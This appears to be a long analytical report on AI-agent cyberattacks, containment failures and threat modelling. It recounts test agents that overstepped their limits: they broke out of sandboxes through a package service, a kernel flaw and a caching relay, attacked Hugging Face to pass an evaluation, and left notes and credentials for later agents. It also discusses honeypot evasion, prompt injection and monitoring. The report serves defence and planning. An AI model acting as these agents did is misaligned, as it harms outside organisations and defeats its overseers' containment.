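In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its commercial setup could achieve roughly a hundredfold cut. It compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models with the instructions and surrounding software in its commercial products.

OpenAI published this result without the original rate or the number of runs. How many incidents remain depends on the original rate, since a hundredfold cut from 50% leaves one incident in 200 runs, while the same cut from 1% leaves one in 10,000. OpenAI also describes the commercial setup as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

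A later OpenAI test gives some idea of the starting rate. It measures how often a model goes beyond its assigned scope when given a difficult or impossible task. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its commercial safeguards did so 48.2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0% of the time. If the earlier test started from a rate similar to Sol's, a hundredfold cut would still leave about five incidents in every 1,000 runs.

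Astra's result of zero incidents is encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. As a rule of thumb, zero incidents in n independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so after 500 runs without an incident the true rate could still be about 0.6%. The test is also a honeypot, which offers the model bait, so a model that recognised the bait would pass too. Socket reports that Astra attempted supply chain attacks elsewhere in testing. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install.

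The hundredfold figure may in one respect understate how well customers are protected, because it covers only the instructions and surrounding software. Customers also get the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, and Codex offers an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested.

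But capability evaluations and criminals' open-weight models usually run without these protections, so p is unchanged for those runs. The experiment also covers only ExploitGym, where the agent's job is to write exploits, so the reduction could be larger or smaller for an agent that answers customers' emails.

### What more capable models change

Much of the case for expecting more incidents rests on what the newest models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest simulated company network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than earlier AISI networks and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the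 NCSC reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its test networks before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

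In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. So in under eight months, the best models went from first beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating a well-defended one.

The test conditions favoured the models, though. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the safeguards were off, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In July AISI acknowledged that its test networks also lacked penalties for setting off alerts. Google has found that current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, so a real security team would probably have stopped some of these runs. A 15-hour attack gives such a team time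 to react, unless it happens over a weekend when no one is on duty.

All 12 successes were also against the same network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat Zero Energy, but they are much weaker evidence of what share of real companies it could beat.

Irregular has tried models on a wider range of targets, including real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

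| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Socket adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The improvement on ordinary targets matters more for the number of incidents, because few organisations are fully hardened. These results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat Zero Energy in well under half the time GPT-6 Astra took.

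The low cost means many more people can afford attacks of this kind. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reproduces a RAND scale that sorts attackers by resources. Hobbyists, at the bottom, have up to $1,000 and several days, while major criminal groups have up to $1 million and several months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run fits a hobbyist's budget and schedule. Attacks also require less skill than before. According to *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026), the operator of an agent framework such as ARTEX needs to provide only a target and an objective.

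A hobbyist would still need a comparable model without safeguards, and open-weight models are the most obvious source. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports an AISI finding that open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on a test called The Last Ones. If that gap held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking by about June 2027. That date is a rough guide at best, because the gap comes from a single, easier test and could widen. AISI also found that a standard test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

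Better tools lead to more attacks only if attackers want to carry out more. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. A ransomware gang already wants as many paying victims as it can manage, so it should carry out more attacks if they become cheaper. A spy agency that wants one ministry's files has less reason to attack many other organisations.

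### Forecasts and their record

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) was a forecasting question about disruption to critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The 67 participants' final combined forecast put the chance at 4%, and no such attack occurred.

The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0. The crowd's 4% forecast scored 0.0016, but a 30% forecast would still have scored a respectable 0.09. An uneventful half-year is only about 1.4 times as likely with a true probability of 4% as with 30%, so this one result is only weak evidence that the crowd's forecast was the better one.

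The question was also narrow and closed early, which makes the 4% a poor guide to 2027. A modest disruption was enough, such as a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million, but the attack had to involve substantial use of AI, according to credible reports, and a government or established security company had to link it to a state. Criminal attacks didn't count, and neither did espionage that left services running. The question closed a week before OpenAI's agents began the campaign that reached Hugging Face, and about two months before the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks increase.

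The first part of a more dramatic prediction did not come true on schedule. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from AI 2027, a detailed story about how AI might develop, describes self-replicating AI systems that operate without human oversight. They appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November. No such system was publicly known at the end of that month, and 100,000 copies would be hard to miss, especially since in the scenario they disrupt power grids and prompt an international response.

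The scenario may still be partly right about deliberate attacks. It assumes problems start when a capable model becomes openly available and people run copies of it, mostly to earn money. Criminals have since begun using agents based on open-weight models. But in the reported cases attackers use AI as a tool, and no system copies itself from one rented server to the next.

Google's prediction was less dramatic and did better. In November 2025, it forecast that attackers' use of AI would move "decisively from the exception to the norm" in 2026, and that they would increasingly adopt agents to automate steps of an attack (quoted in MSSP Alert). The part about agents came true. The claim about the norm can't be checked because nobody has measured what share of attacks involve AI. The forecast was also cautious, since *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) explains that Google based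 it on trends it was already observing.

A year later, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) stated in its title what the company had previously only anticipated. The post also promotes a Google product that defends against such attacks, which is a reason to give more weight to the evidence in Google's technical report than to the headline.

The NCSC has the longest series of forecasts, and it uses a scale on which "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, which looked ahead to 2025, judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. That forecast is hard to grade because attacks can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI. The assessment also made a riskier forecast, that sophisticated uses of AI would probably remain limited to attackers with resources such as good training data. This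 overlooked how easily an attacker can use someone else's model. The espionage group of September 2025 used Claude and did not need to train its own model.

More recent official warnings have predicted change sooner. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin found that the nature of that transformation was still unclear by September. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This supports Horne's forecast of a rise, though a rise in one kind of attack doesn't show that the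 total is unprecedented.

OpenAI has similarly warned that it expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents like its own. It calls this "a credible near-term threat" to companies and predicts more sophisticated attacks than the one on Hugging Face. It gives no date or probability, so nobody can prove it wrong. Known criminal operations have used several agents together, but none has coordinated them on the scale seen in July. The warning therefore looks right about attackers' interest, but its prediction of greater sophistication is so far unproven.

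Dean expects China to steal the most advanced American model in early 2027, which would give it a powerful hacking tool that no provider could monitor or switch off. Security professionals he polled anonymously at AI security workshops strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading US model before 2030. In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 press release, the NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's view of the threat to older technology.

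| Source | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | China steals the leading US model | Early 2027 |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | About a million self-replicating AIs | Early 2027 |
| NCSC | AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure | November 2028 |
| RUSI | Attackers probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | 2028 |
| Workshop poll by Dean | A state steals a leading US model | Before 2030 |

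The NCSC's infrastructure forecast resembles the question to which the RAND crowd gave a 4% probability, but its conditions are much easier to meet. It allows about two years instead of six months, and its headline doesn't require a state attacker or a service outage. A high probability for the NCSC forecast would therefore be consistent with a low one for the RAND question. The two forecast thefts could happen without anyone outside the company and its government hearing of them, so it may be hard to tell whether those forecasts were right even after their deadlines.

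### Reasons to expect fewer incidents

Developers can do more to prevent containment failures than any other kind of incident. Most of the summer's test break-ins began with an internet connection that should not have been there, and checking for such connections takes little effort. OpenAI has gone further by restricting its research systems to approved destinations and requiring two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk agents. It has also shut down the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

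That last estimate relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. The second layer of isolation helps most if it shares no causes of failure with the first. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one forgotten service offers a way around both, they will fail together as often as an agent finds that service.

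Even with better containment, the total number of failures could stay about the same if developers run far more agents. If a developer published both its incident rate and its number of runs, outsiders could see which is changing faster.

The best reason for optimism about deliberate attacks is that AI also finds flaws for the people who fix them, and an attacker's agent can't use a flaw on a system where it has been fixed. Martin reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, patched more than a thousand in October.

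Patches help only where people install them before attackers learn from them. The NCSC's forecast about old technology reflects this, since many old systems no longer receive patches. In the short term, the record number of patches may reduce attacks on well-run networks while increasing them on neglected ones. In the longer term it should reduce attacks on both, provided that programmers and their AI tools add flaws more slowly than others remove them.

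Defenders will also adapt. Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools, reports that attacking agents took over all of its static test networks, but succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time after it added AI defenders. The company has an interest in this result, and the range is wide, from stopping every attack to failing more than half the time. Still, it shows how much the results of a test such as Zero Energy could change if someone were defending the network. RAND recommends that future tests include active defenders for this reason.

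The NCSC, which helped review Zero Energy's design, does not assume that defenders will adapt without prompting. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Thousands of separate organisations must each decide to pay for better defences, while an improved attack tool can be copied once a single developer has built it.

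### Frequency and severity

The number of incidents can rise while the typical incident becomes less harmful. Cheap agents make small targets worth attacking, and many of those attacks will fail or steal little. Horne warned about the number of incidents, while the RAND question was about serious disruption, so the same year could bring an unprecedented rise in incidents and little serious disruption to infrastructure.

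Rare large incidents may still account for most of the harm. Suppose a company expects 100 small incidents a year at $5,000 each, and each year has a 2% chance of a large one that costs $100 million. The small ones cost it $500,000 a year, and the large one costs $2 million a year on average, even though it doesn't happen in 49 years out of 50. If the company judged its risk by last year's incidents, it would usually miss four-fifths of its expected annual loss.

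How often an agent goes out of bounds depends on its training, its instructions and the number of runs, but the damage it does depends more on its skill and what it can reach. AISI's agents did no known harm, whereas OpenAI's took control of another company's machines.

Newer models may therefore make incidents less frequent but more severe. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, so Astra misbehaved about half as often. But Astra also broke into Zero Energy in every run it completed, while Sol never did. A company that replaced Sol with Astra and changed nothing else might have fewer incidents, but those that did occur might be worse.

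## How threat models change

When an organisation writes its threat model, it decides which of these incidents to prepare for. Most threat models describe human attackers and leave out some dangers because a human would lack the skill, time or interest to cause them. Several of those reasons apply less to autonomous agents.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated operations "require continuous human direction, proceed linearly" or are limited by human attention and coordination. Dropping these assumptions affects almost every part of a conventional threat model.

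### Attacker, skill and resources

A threat model usually begins with a list of people who might mean harm, such as criminals, spies and disgruntled employees. That list still works for deliberate attacks, but threat models also need to include AI agents that break into systems without anyone intending it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's staff found out days later.

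Attackers' technical skill may also be a poor guide to the risk they pose, though defenders tend to rank attackers by it and expect only the best to get far into a network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. A user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of attack techniques was an equally poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

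The score measures how worrying each use of Claude was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, so most seem to have wanted help preparing attacks. But the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues saw more people of low or moderate skill using Claude inside live networks. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

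An attacker's resources used to be mainly staff and money, so a defender could assume that a small gang would go after the most promising targets and give up on difficult ones. That assumption is weaker now that agents can work on many targets at once and GPT-6.2 Astra can take over AISI's hardest test network for a median of $168.

### Goal, path and time

Working out what an attacker would want is still a good way to plan for thieves and spies. It would not have helped the companies that agents entered during Irregular's tests, several of which merely shared a name with a fictional target. Hugging Face could hardly have predicted its attackers' goal either, because the attackers were looking for information about a scorer that did not exist.

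Many threat models show an attack as a line from the internet to something valuable, with barriers along it. OpenAI designed its controls on research agents to prevent unauthorised network traffic and track what each model did online. But the agents used one of the barriers, OpenAI's internal package service, to get out.

Another OpenAI sandbox had a similar weakness earlier in 2026. The security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's sandbox for running code blocked ordinary web traffic but left open another channel that could have carried users' data out, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. OpenAI fixed this in February, and there was no sign that anyone had abused it. A threat model that recorded only "no internet access" would have missed this channel.

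Defenders often rely on having some time before anyone notices a mistake. OpenAI warns that security gaps often appear by accident, sometimes through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, and that attackers with groups of agents may exploit them rapidly. If an organisation reviews its threat model only once a year, the model can be wrong for most of that year.

An attack may also outlast the agents that began it. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. The new agents ran on a different model, but they used the key material to regain administrator rights there. Agents may leave their knowledge of a network where later agents can find it, whereas defenders can reasonably hope that human intruders' knowledge leaves with them.

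### Small weaknesses in combination

Security teams commonly keep a list of weaknesses, rate each one, fix the serious ones and postpone the rest. OpenAI is concerned that agents combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into paths "that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". For example, the leaked Hugging Face credentials gave the agents only an ordinary user's upload rights until the agents combined them with zero-days.

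Human intruders combine weaknesses too, but they have less time to search for combinations that work. A company that has postponed fixing 30 minor weaknesses has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible sets of three. If a person needed five minutes to consider each set of three, checking them all would take about 338 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Nearly all the sets would be useless, so few people would bother. An agent can check them for far less money, and it needs to find only one that works.

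The defender faces the same number of combinations but knows more about the network. A company can start from the few things it most needs to protect and work backwards through the accounts and machines that lead to each, instead of checking all 4,060 sets. A minor weakness on one of those routes deserves a higher rating than the same weakness on a machine that leads to none of them.

### Targets that were not worth the effort

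Small organisations had some protection because they were unprofitable to attack, and cheap agents reduce that protection. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that state-linked and criminal hackers are already using agentic tools to find new victims.

Attackers can also use a system that holds nothing worth stealing as a base for attacks on others. OpenAI's agents worked from the test application on Modal, which did not require a login. From 9 to 13 July they also stored credentials and other material in somebody's account at an outside storage service. The owners of the application and the account apparently had little else that the agents wanted. An organisation that considers only what a thief might steal from it would overlook this kind of use.

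Being small still helps, though, because criminals have to sell what they steal, and a spy agency is unlikely to spend months on a small business. Most small firms will probably face more low-cost, automated attempted attacks by software that looks for any weakness.

### An organisation's own agent

The intruder may also be an AI agent that the organisation itself installed. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced joint guidance on such agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). In it, the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and partner agencies describe five kinds of risk and give an invented example of each.

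| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A purchasing agent approves payments for an intruder |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A support agent relies on old permission checks, which lets an intruder reach billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways its owner did not want | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to |
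| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents pass vague subtasks around until the system strains, then accept made-up results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused a result | Several agents handle a payment wrongly, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

The kinds overlap. In the purchasing case, the company gives its agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An intruder then takes over a minor tool the agent uses. The intruder isn't authorized to approve payments, but the agent is, and it carries out the intruder's requests. Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy". A threat model should therefore cover everyone who can influence an agent, which may include anyone whose emails it reads.

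An agent can also cause damage when nobody is manipulating it. The agencies warn that agents take unintended shortcuts, misread vague instructions and may behave differently during a test, so good test results offer only limited reassurance. Nobody intends this kind of damage, so it is more useful to ask what the agent can reach and what it might do if its task proved impossible than to ask who would want to cause harm. A bookkeeping agent that can't find a bank statement might report the gap, or it might look for a colleague's bank login. Irregular's simulated office agents behaved in roughly the second way.

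The agencies generally advise organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and standards mature. They recommend putting containment and the ability to undo an agent's actions ahead of efficiency. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Letting a coding agent change a live customer database goes well beyond these limits.

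The agencies also recommend managing these risks within an organisation's existing security framework and basing threat models on current catalogues of attacks on AI, such as MITRE's ATLAS. MITRE (2026) has developed practice scenarios for ATLAS, including one about tricking an organisation's chatbot. But the agencies caution that such catalogues mostly cover the weaknesses of language models and may omit attacks that only agents make possible.

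The guidance helps in deciding what belongs in a threat model but not how likely each item is, because the cases are invented and the agencies give no rates. The agencies were prescient in warning that agents might use hidden channels to spread malicious plans among themselves. Eleven days later, an OpenAI agent left its first note for other agents. However, the agencies described trouble that starts with a compromised agent, and nobody had compromised OpenAI's agent.

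### The missing entry in ATT&CK

ATT&CK, MITRE's main catalogue of intruders' methods, sorts them into stages called tactics. Each tactic is a goal, such as gaining higher privileges, and techniques are ways of reaching it. Companies use ATT&CK to compare incidents and to check which techniques they could detect. In the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees warns that it is "not a strict timeline", because attackers skip some stages and repeat others.

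Guru and colleagues matched the activity of the 832 banned accounts to the version of ATT&CK then in use. They recorded 13,873 observations, and every one fitted an existing category. Between them, the accounts used all 14 tactics. (ATT&CK now has 15, because MITRE split one in two in April 2026, as MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) explain.)

The perfect fit is less impressive than it looks, because the method was unlikely to record behaviour that had no ATT&CK category. Guru and colleagues picked out the techniques in a summary of each account's activity and matched them to ATT&CK. They note that ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack, decides on the spot where to go next, or carries out its decisions without a person.

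The espionage campaign of September 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because Claude connected the techniques and ran them with little supervision. MITRE lists the campaign's steps under ordinary entries, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and using valid accounts. It also has an entry for obtaining AI tools, but nothing it listed for the campaign covers using an agent to run the operation.

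A company could therefore check its defences against all 30 techniques in the campaign and still be unprepared. Suppose it can detect every one, but its analysts take an average of two hours to get to an alert. That delay might be acceptable against an intruder who tries a few techniques a day, but an agent could try several before anyone had read the first alert.

MITRE has since updated the catalogue. According to its October *Updates* (2026), version 20 added techniques that target or use AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The additions Rees marks as new include two forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that make it misbehave. Those entries help with the confused deputy, but they describe attacks on AI systems, not attacks that AI systems run. Anthropic was discussing the missing behaviours with MITRE in June, and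 some may still be missing.

Whether ATT&CK should fill this gap is debatable. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes ATT&CK as a catalogue of behaviour rather than tools, and argues that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions the same. By that reasoning, an AI agent that chooses its next step no more needs a separate entry than a human hacker does. Guru and colleagues offer a practical reason to fill the gap, which is that investigators need shared terms for the behaviour that distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. Recording how fast an intruder worked and who made the decisions might meet that need without a new technique.

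### The case that the fundamentals are unchanged

The SANS Internet Storm Center similarly argues, in its analysis of the Hugging Face attack, that AI makes attacks cheaper but does not change how they fundamentally work. Once the agents could run code on Hugging Face's machines, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. The remedies are familiar: least privilege, credentials that expire quickly, and monitoring for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".

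Much evidence supports this position. The NCSC saw no novel weaknesses in the autumn's AI-assisted attacks, and everything that Guru and colleagues recorded fit into a catalogue of human methods. Even OpenAI, which calls the July attack "a critical shift in the security landscape", grants that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". It considers least privilege, separation between systems and strong authentication as important as ever.

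Some of the supporting detail is now out of date. SANS wrote in July that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks in benchmarks such as ExploitGym. A month later, OpenAI reported that its models had produced a correct answer to 78% of ExploitGym's tasks at least once. OpenAI's measure is more generous, because it counts a single success in many attempts, even if the answer didn't come from the intended exploit. Even so, SANS's figure is no longer a safe guide to what an attacker's agent can do. SANS also advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborated it. Hugging Face's records and outside investigators have since corroborated most of it.

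The two sides disagree more about how alarmed to be than about defences. If AI attackers use old techniques, existing defences should still work, and an organisation doesn't need a separate set for AI attackers. But familiar techniques don't justify keeping old estimates of how often attacks will come or how quickly they will unfold. Many organisations know the fundamentals but have postponed implementing them because of those estimates.

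### A small firm's threat model, before and after

The dental practice with the half-page threat model now plans to install an AI agent that reads patients' emails, updates the appointment book and chases unpaid invoices.

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A thief or a former employee | Also a criminal's agents, a stray test agent or the practice's own agent |
| Skill | Low, since an expert would choose a hospital | Possibly high, even if the person behind the attack has little |
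| Resources | A few evenings of one person's time | Thousands of cheap attempts |
| Goal | Patient records | Also a base for attacking others, or no goal that concerns the practice |
| Path | The booking page or a stolen password | Also combinations of minor weaknesses, and any email the agent reads |
| Time | A contractor's monthly visit is soon enough | Attacks on a new flaw may begin within a day |

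Because of the new version, the practice reviews three weaknesses it had rated minor. An old copy of the booking page is still online, the reception login can open the backup folder, and a file in that folder contains the password to the records server. Each rating seemed reasonable because the old page holds no patient data, only two people use the reception login, and outsiders can't open the folder. Together, however, the weaknesses might give an attacker a path from the internet to the patient records. Changing the server's password and deleting the file closes that path, even if the contractor needs another month to fix the rest.

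The supplier of the booking agent suggests giving it the practice manager's login, which would be convenient. The practice asks what the worst result would be if the agent misunderstood an email, or if someone posing as a patient asked it to forward a medical file. With the manager's login, the agent could send out any record or delete them all. If it had its own login that opened only the appointment book and the invoices, it could mix up appointments and annoy some patients. Patients often mention their health in emails, so the joint guidance might rule out even an agent with this limited access.

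The former employee stays at the top of the list because the old login still works and takes minutes to switch off. For the other threats, the practice can roughly estimate whether a fix is worth its price. Suppose a serious breach would cost $60,000 and the practice used to expect one every 200 years, an average loss of $300 a year. A contractor offers to halve the risk for $600 a year by closing unused accounts and checking what each login can open. At the old rate, this work would have saved $150 a year, less than its price. If the practice now expects a breach every 20 years, the same work saves $1,500 a year and is worth buying.

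## Limiting what an AI attacker can reach

Preventive controls limit what an attacker can reach before anyone responds. They matter more against AI agents because people have little time to step in. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes intrusions in which attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security researcher Florian Roth points out in Zorz's article *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive within seconds, but the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour.

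An organisation that runs agents needs these controls in two directions, to hold its own agents in and to keep other people's out.

### Holding an organisation's own agents in

OpenAI first tried to contain its test agents by fixing individual flaws. On 5 and 6 July 2026, after the agents had crashed its internal package service, OpenAI revoked their shared credential, blocked the parts of the service they had exploited and limited the kinds of request they could send. The first three attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt service failed, but an agent reached a public website less than 47 hours after the service came back online.

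The plan OpenAI published in August starts from a more pessimistic assumption, that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine, possibly through a zero-day. The aim is that agents that do so can reach almost nothing else.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run inside virtual machines. Before the incident, it ran agents' code in containers. A container shares its kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine that hosts it, so a single kernel flaw can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program that takes control of that kernel still has to get past the software that simulates the hardware. On 19 July, agents used a kernel flaw to escape one of the package service's containers and gain full control of the host machine. The flaw was already public, so faster patching might have stopped them too.

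OpenAI also prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another system. On 9 July, an agent took over the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package service, which the controls allowed it to use. The ban on indirect access is meant to prevent such workarounds.

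As an exception to the ban, workflows that need web content can get it from a caching service. OpenAI will have to watch this exception closely because, on 26 May, agents used its caching service to send data out as well as to fetch pages, and set up a relay on an outside website. A service that only provides stored copies gives an agent much less opportunity for such misuse than one that fetches live pages. OpenAI now allows live fetching only case by case, for workloads outside the high-risk group.

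OpenAI applies two separate sets of network restrictions to high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. If an agent gets around the first, the second should still block its traffic. OpenAI has also added controls to stop a workload, or a service that agents have taken over, from changing its own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents had used stolen cloud credentials to create new public entry points to OpenAI's network, which may have exposed some internal systems to outsiders.

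The package service is gone from this research environment. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can still reach, so that none of them offers a less protected way around the barriers. More generally, any service an agent can send a request to is part of its containment, even if engineers think of it as background infrastructure. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommends isolating agents' test environments as strictly as those where analysts run malware, with no path to the credentials for live systems.

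OpenAI is also expanding its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, which may reveal an agent's plan to break out before the agent acts on it. These measures matter most in capability evaluations, because those run without the commercial safeguards that cut attacks on infrastructure roughly a hundredfold in OpenAI's experiments.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests mainly needed a simpler fix, which was to close internet connections that should not have existed. Anthropic now also has monitors that can block an agent's action during a run.

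A company that merely uses agents faces a milder version of the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the British agency's warning that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. That is a reason to set limits in advance instead of relying on supervision. The dental practice from the earlier examples could do this without a cluster firewall, by letting its booking agent send email only to addresses on the patient list. A stranger who tricked the agent into forwarding a medical file would then not receive it.

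### Why layers must be independent

Suppose an organisation has three layers of protection and each one stops 90% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If a single shared flaw causes every failure, any attempt that passes the first layer also passes the other two, so 1 in 10 gets through, the same as with one layer.

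Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that one attempt in 100 uses a flaw that defeats every layer, and that the layers' other failures are independent. Each layer still stops 90% of attempts overall. Out of 10,000 attempts, these numbers would get through on average:

| How the layers fail | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 1 |
| One attempt in 100 uses a shared flaw | 107 | 101 |
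| A shared flaw causes every failure | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, a fourth layer stops only about six more attempts, whereas fixing the shared flaw would stop about 100. An organisation with several layers should therefore look for what they have in common before it buys another. Two firewalls from different manufacturers are not independent if one administrator account controls both, because a thief needs only one password. OpenAI's sandboxes and its network block were different technologies, but both let traffic through to the package service.

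At the top row's odds of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would still expect ten successes, although real attempts resemble each other and would tend to fail or succeed together. Three good layers may be enough to stop an attacker who tries only twice, but they are less likely to stop an AI agent that can keep trying for days.

OpenAI's argument that agents facing several independent controls must get past all of them "simultaneously" seems too optimistic. The July agents got past barriers one at a time over several days, and posted what they had learned on a message board for others to use. Layered controls protect best if the failure of one sets off an alert and somebody repairs it before the next one fails.

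### Keeping other people's agents out

Official advice on attacks by AI agents is largely older advice, given with more urgency. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published on 30 November, followed numerous incidents in US federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. CISA found that the agents target the same vulnerabilities as earlier attacks but let attackers try more organisations and more ways into each. It urges organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch promptly, strengthen logins, apply least privilege and divide up their networks.

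CISA also refers defenders to *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), guidance published on 30 October by Google's threat analysts and its incident response unit, Mandiant. It addresses what Google calls "machine-speed intrusions", in which attackers use ARTEX or similar frameworks. According to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), attackers already explored networks, attacked credentials and exploited web applications, and they use ARTEX to do so faster. Each measure on CISA's list makes at least one of these activities harder.

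Unlike patching, reducing exposure works against flaws nobody has discovered, because attackers can't directly exploit a service they can't reach. Roth proposes "defensive minimalism", which means cutting what outsiders can reach down to what people need for their work. He argues that searching even forgotten subdomains and archived copies of a website takes agents little effort. The FBI likewise warns that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and staff applications. The dental practice's old booking page is one such system, and the practice can take it down for free.

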